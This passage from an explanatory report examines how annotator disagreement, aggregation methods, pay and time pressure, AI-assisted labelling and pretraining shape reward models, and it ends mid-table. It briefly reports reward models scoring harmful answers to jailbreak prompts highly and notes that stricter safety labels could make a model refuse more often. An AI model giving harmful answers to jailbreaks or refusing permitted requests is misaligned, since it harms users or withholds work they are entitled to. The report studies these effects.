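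Researchers can use these profiles to fit one reward model to the British ratings and another to the American ones, then compare how they score the same answers. That would show whether reward models learn the difference between the groups, as long as individuals rate consistently. Other researchers have since examined that consistency. To find out whether chatbots would behave differently, researchers would have to train a chatbot with each reward model.

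*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that alignment training created disparities between English dialects and in how well models represented opinions from different countries, but also improved performance in several languages. These effects come from the whole procedure, including the choice of prompts and demonstrations, so they don't show that the annotators' own opinions caused the disparities. A model also already has values of some kind after pretraining.

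Hiring mostly non-American annotators doesn't guarantee that a model will treat other varieties of English as well as Standard American English. Ugwuanyi describes a 2024 study in which Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English. Replies to non-standard varieties contained 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning content than replies to Standard American English. Few of InstructGPT's contractors were American, though the later models may have had different annotators. The gap may come partly from OpenAI's instructions, which the contractors were following, and from pretraining, where much of the web text is in standard American English.

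## What does training do with disagreement, and with answers that reflect no opinion?

Two annotators may choose different answers because their values differ, or because one of them misread the question. Some annotators have no opinion and pick an answer only because the task requires it. In each case, the reward model receives the same kind of record, which contains two answers and the annotator's choice.

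### How often annotators agree

Annotators of preference data usually agree more often than the half of the time expected if they chose between two answers by tossing a coin, but often not by much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an OpenAI project in which people compared summaries. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and safety. For *TaP* (2025), annotators compared answers to 300 prompts and could declare a tie. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three raters compared answers in the same conversations. The table also gives figures for InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

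| Source | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced the training data | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group who produced none | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers making one overall choice | 62% |
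| *TaP* | Annotators with one another | nearly 80% |
| *AttuneBench* | Three raters, average of the three pairs | 58% |

The projects differ too much to rank by agreement. Bai and colleagues measured agreement on about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were harder than average. They had also picked their crowdworkers for the quality of their writing. Two of the three *AttuneBench* raters agreed with each other on 49% of pairs, no better than chance.

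An average also hides where annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. On 24% of the pairs, annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

Some disagreement comes from combining two questions into one. When the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69% of pairs for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% for a single overall choice. Two people can agree that an answer is both more helpful and riskier, but disagree about whether helpfulness or safety matters more.

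AI judges agree with one another far more often, consistently above 90% in *TaP*. Their labels therefore vary less, but the agreement could come from a shared bias.

### What an agreement rate can't reveal

An agreement rate of 73% could arise in at least three ways. Every annotator might independently pick the better answer 84% of the time and make a mistake otherwise. Or 84% of people might sincerely prefer one answer in each pair and 16% the other. Or everyone might agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. A developer could correct for the mistakes in the first case by hiring more annotators per pair. In the second case there is no error to fix, and in the third, more than half of the labels contain no information.

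One way to help separate these cases is to see whether people still disagree after talking. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Many of their disagreements were probably oversights that a conversation could correct, although colleagues also defer to one another.

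People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is so small that this difference could be chance. They could also answer "about the same", so not every mismatch was a reversal. Still, if people often fail to repeat their own choices after three days, a good part of the disagreement between people may have nothing to do with values.

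Developers commonly respond by throwing out weak preferences. The memory study tested its reward model only on the "much better" pairs, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison marked with the weakest available preference. This removes a lot of noise, but also the record that people found the two answers about equally good.

### Majority votes and reliability scores

A developer that pays several people to judge each pair can use the majority's choice. In the summary project, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. That gain is close to what we would expect if people made mistakes independently. If annotators and researchers each independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, one annotator would agree with a researcher on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three would agree on 78%.

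Voting makes sense if one summary really is better, but less so for a question such as whether a joke is offensive, where the minority may have understood the joke correctly. In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues call the habit of using votes to remove such disagreement a "consensus trap". They describe jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of a simulated panel. Changing the panel changed 14% of its verdicts on whether a text was toxic.

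In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more refined method than voting, with medical records in mind. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and the right answers at the same time:

1. Take a majority vote on each item as a first guess at the right answers.
2. Count how often each annotator matches those guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often.
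4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In the simplest version, with two equally common labels, an annotator who is right with probability q gets a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). Someone who clicks at random has q = 0.5, so their weight is zero. Someone who misread the scale and is nearly always wrong gets a negative weight, which makes their labels useful too. The full method estimates separate error rates for each kind of label, so it can detect that an annotator reports too much harm, for example.

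The method assumes that every item has one right answer, so it can treat a minority view as error. Suppose ten annotators mark answers about medicines as acceptable or harmful. They agree on 70% of the answers. The other 30% contain schedules for coming off a drug, which six annotators consider harmful and four consider acceptable. The first vote labels every schedule harmful. Allowing for a few slips, the method then rates the six as about 95% accurate, with a weight of 2.94 each, and the four as about 70% accurate, with a weight of 0.85 each. If a new schedule goes to one of the six and three of the four, the one outweighs the three by 2.94 to 2.54. The four receive less weight because they consistently applied their own standard.

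Neither technique works when each pair has only one label, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, where the crowdworker who held a conversation also chose between the answers. When crowdworkers disagree, the reward model is then trained to fit all their conflicting choices on similar pairs.

### From a 60% majority to a 98% habit

Munir and colleagues list the Bradley–Terry formula among the methods that preserve disagreement, which is right for the reward model alone. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the score gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the formula converts that gap back into 60%. Bai and colleagues checked this on real data and found that the scores of reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted the splits very well.

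The split can disappear in reinforcement learning, as the earlier calculation about wordy abstracts suggested. To see why, say the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and let x be the probability that it gives A after training. Training tries to maximise the expected score minus the drift penalty:

x · ln 1.5 − β[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

The first term grows as the model gives A more often. The bracket measures the drift and is zero at x = 0.5. Setting the slope of the expression to zero gives ln 1.5 = β ln(x/(1 − x)), so the expression is highest when the odds of A over B are 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 and the model gives A 60% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

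| Annotators who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Bai and colleagues set the penalty at 0.001 and thought it probably had little effect during most of the training. At that value, the formula makes even a 51% majority almost certain to win, though real training stops well short of the optimum. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave B 99 times as often as A, training that favoured A by 58 to 1 would still leave A the less common answer, at about 37%. Bai and colleagues also say that there is no good reason to use the raw score as the reward and that they did so because earlier projects had, so amplification on this scale is partly a matter of convention.

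Siding with the majority isn't always a fault. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the same split as among the annotators. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of users, while a model that gives A to a random 60% of them and B to the rest satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If a chatbot has to treat everyone the same, siding with the majority is the better policy on any one question. But if the same people are in the minority on every question, they never get the answer they prefer. And if the 60/40 split depended on which annotators happened to be working that week, training has made the model consistently favor an answer that won by chance.

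### How a third answer can change the winner

Most prompts have many possible answers, and the answers that annotators happen to compare can decide which one wins. Take three replies to a user who wants a schedule for coming off sertraline. Reply A only refers the user to the prescriber. Reply B explains how tapering works and leaves the schedule to the prescriber. Reply C gives an eight-week schedule. A cautious 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want the chatbot to be informative and rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the replies win this share of their comparisons:

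| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both others, but B has the best average because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when 60% chose A. With β = 0.1 and three replies that were equally likely at the start, the optimal policy gives B about 95% of the time. If annotators had compared only A with B, the optimal policy would give A 98% of the time.

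Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. Under their assumptions, a reward model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Here B averages 1.4 points, A 1.2 and C 0.4.

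The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. But developers draw their pairs from the current model's answers. If the model stops writing schedules after the first round, new annotators will compare only A with B, and the new comparisons will favour A. The poor answers a model produces can therefore affect which good answers it learns to prefer.

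It is reasonable for B to win, since nobody ranks it last. But probably few developers have deliberately chosen a rule that can rank a widely acceptable answer above the majority's first choice.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of value from reading about it and 20% each gain twenty. The average gain is 3.2 units per user, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. But if hidden differences between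 people affect all the answers in the same way, the reward model usually ranks the answers correctly.

Under a Borda count, voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the sertraline example, the cautious 60% could make A win by pretending to prefer the schedule, C, to the explanation, B. Paid annotators rarely know enough about a project to try this, and they have to satisfy reviewers. Users who send feedback to a public chatbot are freer to try.

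The team also ran an experiment on disagreement that comes from the instructions, using Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both.

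Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where the labels conflict. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the figure to 13% for the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, but the experiment shows that a developer can record disagreement and use it.

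### Answers with no opinion behind them

This assumes that a choice expresses a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

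Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data too contains answers that reflect no opinion, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine people's answers. They distinguish four kinds of response. The examples in the table come from the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbot answers up to 100. Each example shows one person's scores for the same exchange on different occasions.

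| Kind of response | What the annotator does | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference and answers because the task requires it | "Hello", answered with a greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask better questions, interpret with caution |
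| Measurement artifact | Misreads the task or the answer | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, possibly an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | Train on it and respect differences |

In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The team also identified non-attitudes largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which made it almost inevitable that all 18 greetings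 and similar pleasantries would end up in that category. And people in PRISM saw several answers side by side, so someone might give a plain greeting 10 next to a livelier one and 100 next to a bad one.

For their second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. On these pairs, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

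A pair of wordings about finding weaknesses in an app is more convincing evidence than the reactor example. The two averaged 48 and 49, so the group saw no difference overall, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. In the reactor example, the group scored the first wording 15 points higher on average, so people may have seen a real difference between the two.

Votes from annotators with no opinion weaken the preference of those who have one if they split evenly, and can reverse it if they lean the other way. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators have an opinion about two answers, and 18 of them prefer the shorter one. If the other 70 split evenly, the shorter answer wins by 53 to 47. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes it 77% of the time, compared with 98% if only the 30 had voted. Now suppose that people with no opinion tend to click on the longer answer, and 42 of the 70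 do so. The longer answer wins by 54 to 46, and the model writes it 83% of the time, even though most annotators with an opinion preferred the shorter one.

### The prompts that changed sides

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators in *PluriHarms* flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they took the variation in each annotator's scores among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided it by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. They then split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

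The appendix gives smaller numbers. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11, some or all of which may be among the same 17. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. The paper also reports that filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

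Even 11% would matter for a safety policy, but these prompts were unusually likely to flip because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline ones. Panels of five are also unstable. If 60% of people consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will vote the other way 32% of the time. Repeating the draws should have averaged out most of this random variation in the comparison, but a developer that pays for five labels per prompt gets only one draw.

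The measure of inconsistency has a more serious weakness, because it compares scores for different prompts, and *PluriHarms* deliberately includes both mild and severe ones. Someone who gives a mild question about theft 10 and a serious one 90 looks less consistent than someone who gives both 80, though the first person may be paying closer attention. This could partly explain why "inconsistent" annotators gave lower harm scores overall (a correlation of −0.65). The team interprets this correlation as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness.

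Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations, that a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that only seven pairs of prompts were available. They also acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical in the data. They don't know how common the problem is in the datasets that developers train on, or whether filtering would improve a reward model. Fatigue and haste could produce some of the same patterns, although the team says the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

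### Noise or a minority view?

Li and colleagues analysed the same *PluriHarms* ratings and concluded nearly the opposite, that disagreement carries information about how people with different values understand harm. People who had more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. Safety models that the team adapted to individual annotators predicted those annotators' ratings better than models without that adaptation.

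However, the traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the team allowed them to combine. Most of the variation is between prompts, which leaves little for any trait to explain, but a good deal of it could still be noise. Adapting a model to individuals might also help because some people give high ratings more often than others, which has little to do with their values.

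In their review, Munir and colleagues take the argument for diversity furthest. They object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose deviations a statistician should correct, and say that standard measures of agreement give developers an incentive to drop people who dissent. This criticism is stronger for hate speech labels than for summary labels. Their own example from conflict zones complicates it, because annotators there disagreed on up to 71% of possible hate speech and, they say, only discussion among local experts could settle such cases. If discussion settles a disagreement, some of the annotators probably lacked context, and recording their first answers as a range of legitimate views would have preserved mistakes. The review covers seven English-language conference series from 2020 to 2025 and leaves out journals, so it may miss some of the statistical work it criticises.

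In principle, both sides could accept the same test, which is to ask annotators the same question again a week later and in different words. A person with a minority view should give the same answer each time, while someone with no opinion often won't. A consistent annotator may still be answering a question the developer didn't ask, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". But the test would have protected the four annotators in the medicines example, who got lower reliability scores because those scores were based on agreement.

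Filtering raters by consistency is still a choice about norms. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so their filter probably wouldn't remove any one group in large numbers, but it would remove the more permissive raters. A developer that used it to clean safety data would get stricter labels, and probably a model that refuses more often, even if its policy stayed the same.

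## How do pay, time pressure and AI assistance change the labels?

Some of the inconsistent labels in the previous section could come from annotators who were tired or in a hurry. An annotator who has five minutes to judge an answer that takes ten to read must skip part of it, and the label won't show which part. Working conditions can therefore change the data even if the annotators, the guidelines and the answers stay the same.

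### How a changed order becomes a rushed label

The pressure often starts when a developer looks at a first batch of data and asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the vendor's cost estimate is too low, and the vendor either cuts pay or tries to make people work faster. People across the industry described this same sequence to Dzieza. Nearly every annotator he interviewed about Mercor said that the demands rose over time while the pay and the time allowed fell.

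Katya's third project there was almost the same as her first, but she also had to find prompts the model failed on. She had no extra time for this and earned $8 an hour less. Another annotator, a retail expert, wrote prompts about inventory dashboards. Her target dropped from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half.

Mercor tracked hours to the second with a program called Insightful, and could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Chris, the television producer, began switching it off while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he went over the target. If many people do this, the recorded times are too short, and a manager who checks them will conclude that the target is realistic.

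Annotators also get little feedback that could improve their work. Chris saw people mention in the project's chat that they had taken longer than the target on a hard task, and the next day they were gone. On Surge's platform, people often find out they have lost the job only when they see an empty task list. One man wondered whether the quality of his work had slipped but had no way to find out. Annotators can't correct the habits that lead to wrong labels if they don't know which labels were wrong, and those who see colleagues disappear learn mainly to work quickly.

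Sudden project changes have a similar effect. When Mercor relaunched its Instagram tagging project at lower pay, thousands of people arrived and found no team leaders, help channel or way to message one another. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, could ask researchers about difficult cases. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That expectation may explain the complaints about job security, but not those about shrinking time targets.

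### A survey of American annotators

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a larger study, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, ran the survey with TechEquity, an advocacy group. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and earned a median of $15 an hour.

Of these workers, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason. Skipping could also distort the data. If careful people skip the longest answers, the labels for those answers come from people who were willing to rush.

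Only 14% of the raters found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and vendors had suspended 31% at some point. One in five said they received tasks several times a day that they weren't adequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google changed its policy on specialised answers in late 2024. Raters who lacked the expertise had previously passed these answers on, but Google now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. For example, a rater with no medical training could judge the tone and grammar of an answer about sertraline and leave the dose unchecked.

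Payment rules can distort the data as well. A Telus worker described getting five paid minutes to review a video that could last three hours. A former annotator at Outlier, Scale's platform, had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't. Someone with ten minutes left on such a task has a reason to submit any failure, even one that comes from a confusing prompt. An annotator writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, recalls that a platform glitch could push a task past its deadline and cost hours of pay.

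The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with grievances were probably more likely to respond to the survey. Both organisations also campaign on the subject. The respondents included search raters, content writers and content moderators, not only people who train chatbots. The report also contains small errors, such as describing the 31% as "nearly a quarter".

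Some workers have warned that these conditions harm the product. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts a newspaper report about a contractor for the vendor Appen who wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". This is testimony from someone who did the job, not a measurement. Neither the survey nor Dzieza's interviews compared labels made under tight and generous time limits, or models trained on such labels.

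### Studies that measured the labels

Experiments on pay give limited support to the workers' view. Beck's doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), cites seven publications which found that higher pay gets more work done but doesn't necessarily make it better. It also cites one study that found an improvement from bonuses for good work and three that didn't.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested bonuses again on 2,784 crowdworkers. Half of them could earn an extra £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but the offer didn't improve accuracy. This was a weak test, because the average participant could expect only about 7.5 pence from the bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee.

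These experiments mostly used short tasks on crowdwork sites, not long ones such as a rubric that takes ten hours. They can also miss the effect of pay on who does the work. If a vendor cuts its rate, people with better options may leave, but an experiment that varies pay only among people who have already accepted the job wouldn't detect this.

Knowing the purpose of the work seems to help too. In one experiment that Beck reviews, requesters told some annotators that their labels would contribute to medical research and others that their labels would be thrown away. Annotators who felt their work was meaningful did more of it and produced better data. Vendors' secrecy may therefore lower data quality.

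There is better evidence that labels change over the course of a task. In two studies of offensive tweets, Beck and co-workers found that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they labeled more tweets. Annotators judged a tweet less hateful when they saw it right after a worse one. Splitting the questions across two screens also changed the labels.

The drift could come from fatigue, practice or getting used to the material, and the studies don't separate these. Shuffling the order for each annotator spreads the drift evenly across the tweets, but the dataset still ends up slightly more lenient than if everyone had stopped early.

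Time pressure remains poorly tested. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between the time people took and their accuracy. When they allowed for age, attitudes and other differences, slower people were somewhat more accurate. But everyone chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show what happens when a vendor halves the time allowed.

### Does an annotator's state of mind reach the model?

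In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. If so, reward models would learn that preference, and chatbots would become more comforting than if the annotators had been calmer.

Suppose annotators make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises their chance of picking the comforting answer from 50% to 65%. They would then pick the comforting answer in 53% of all comparisons. As the previous section showed, reinforcement learning can amplify even a small majority.

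Hiring more annotators wouldn't remove this shift, because it moves the average. Annotators who share a vendor and a schedule may also make correlated judgements. If they work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 annotators provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. They acknowledge that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and that little is known about people who compare chatbot answers. The US survey shows some overlap between the two kinds of work, since 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content.

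The most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material. Only a company with records for each annotator could test that. Outsiders could test whether a model is unusually comforting on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral ones. However, a developer that trained its chatbot to be kind to distressed users would produce the same pattern, so a positive result would be weak evidence about annotators. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since an exhausted annotator might just as easily pick the shorter answer.

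### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

Vendors sell human expertise, so they forbid annotators to use AI. The retail expert broke that rule after her target fell to three and a half hours. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot check whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and make it sound more human.

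This is one person's account. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were widely using language models to write summaries they were supposed to write themselves. The study covered a single writing task on an open site, when chatbots were much weaker than today's, so its rate can't be applied to vendors that screen and monitor their workers. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that keeping AI text out is a constant struggle.

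Any estimate of AI use based on writing style will miss people who disguise AI-written text, as the retail expert did. AI use is even harder to detect in comparison tasks, because an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits only a click. When researchers compare human labels with AI labels, any "human" labels that secretly came from a chatbot will inflate the agreement and make people look easier to replace than they are.

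### Checking a model's draft label

Many projects openly give annotators a model's draft to accept or correct. Munir and colleagues describe a broad shift from producing labels to checking them. They warn of anchoring, in which an answer someone has already seen influences their own judgement. They cite six studies for the claim that people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion instead of doing the work needed to reject it, but they give no figure for this tendency.

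In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" gave the correct value. The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted errors of known types.

| Suggested value | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: a digit had changed | 82% |
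| Wrong: taken from another year or category | about 77% |
| Wrong: broke the rules on what counts | 31% |
| Right, but only a specialist would see why | 21% |

In the third row, most people accepted a wrong answer, which looks like anchoring. But in the last row, 79% rejected a right answer from the "AI". Many participants seem to have checked the suggestion against their own mistaken understanding of the rules. So some of the apparent deference to the "AI" probably comes from not knowing the rules, and telling people to be more critical wouldn't fix that.

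Overall accuracy was 66 to 68%. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%.

Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors than the other half but rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. A developer that asks annotators to justify every disagreement with a draft grade should therefore expect them to accept more draft grades, both correct and incorrect.

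Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more for accuracy than their age, sex or ethnicity. Those who had said in an earlier survey that they were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors. Fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey, but the rest performed much like those who were favourable to AI. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants noticeably more careful later.

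The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't directly measure how much suggestions influenced the labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators corrected many of a model's suggestions, including 99 irrelevant tweets that it had labelled as comments. Those mistakes were easy to see. The team thought annotators might accept more errors as they came to trust a model whose suggestions were usually good.

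Shared suggestions also make agreement a worse guide to quality. Suppose two annotators choose between two labels, each is right on 80% of items, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of items and are both wrong on 4%. Suppose they then see the same draft labels, which are also 80% correct, and each accepts the draft without looking on a random half of the items and labels the rest as before. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree on 76% of items, so the dataset looks more reliable. They are also both wrong on 8% of items, twice as many as before, and comparing their labels can't catch those errors.

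### When assistance improves the data

AI assistance can still be worthwhile. Beck cites studies in which it made labelling faster, lightened the workload or improved poor human labels. Several earlier studies reported no loss of quality, but they measured quality by how often annotators agreed, and starting from the same draft inflates agreement. Beck's own projects used a better standard, the labels of domain experts.

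In one project on satellite images, combining people with a language model showed strong potential to cut costs while maintaining quality. It worked best when the model's stated uncertainty helped decide which images needed an expert. In another project, a model extracted emissions figures from company reports and non-experts checked them, which substantially reduced the work left for specialists.

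A model's draft can also make labels more consistent. That is useful for an emissions figure, which has a right answer. But when annotators judge whether a reply to the sertraline user sounds condescending, the draft could replace their range of views with the model's single view.

AI assistance should help most where annotators can see the error. A pharmacist will probably strike out a wrong withdrawal symptom in a draft rubric, but may not notice that the draft leaves out the warning about stopping the drug suddenly, because there is nothing on the screen to correct. A developer could measure how much its drafts influence annotators by having them label a random sample before they see any suggestion, then comparing those labels with the assisted ones.

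AI drafts and shorter time targets are a bad combination. Beck cites research that found suggestions anchor people more strongly when they have less time to decide. If a vendor introduces AI drafts and shortens the time target to match, annotators will have less time to catch the model's errors, even though catching them has become their main job.

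## How much of a model's behaviour comes from annotation rather than from pretraining or AI-generated data?

Annotators might contribute very little to a model's behaviour. Every model learns from an enormous amount of text before any annotator sees its answers, and developers openly use models to write and judge example answers. If an annotator accepts a chatbot's draft label without reading it, that label is the chatbot's work too.

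The evidence is mixed. Pretraining gives a model default values, which tend to persist unless later training addresses them. A few thousand training examples can change them. Models now write many of those examples, but those models learned partly from people.

### Values a reward model starts with

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may favour some answers before it is trained on any annotations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma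 scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

The ten models showed the same pattern across 54 versions of the question. The team used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (family, friendship, love). On average, the top ten answers from the Gemma reward models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, and the difference between the families was moderate.

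The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and, in a run on about 77,000 comparisons, narrowed only during the first third of training. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another group's reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

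These experiments started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so earlier annotators could have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues checked the versions that had only been pretrained and found the same pattern in their word probabilities, which makes pretraining the likelier source.

A large developer can easily collect more than 100,000 comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2. Presumably few of the comparisons in these experiments had much to do with love or freedom, and a developer that cared about this difference could probably remove it with far fewer comparisons chosen for that purpose. One-word answers are also a narrow test, and the team didn't train chatbots with these reward models to see whether users would notice the difference.

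### When annotators can override pretraining

Pretraining can affect the finished model twice, because both the model in training and the reward model that scores it start from a pretrained model. In the formula given earlier for the best solution under a drift penalty, the final odds of one answer over another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(g/β), where g is the gap between the two reward scores and β is the penalty constant. Pretraining can affect both the starting odds and g.

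Suppose a user asks what to consider when choosing a job, and a chatbot can stress either independence or family. One pretrained model favours independence by three to one, and another favours family by the same ratio. The same annotators supply comparisons for both, and β is 0.1. In two rows of the table, each reward model also inherits a small bias from its starting model, which moves the score gap by 0.1 towards that model's preference.

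| Annotators' choices | Reward model | First model stresses independence | Second model stresses independence |
|---|---|---|---|
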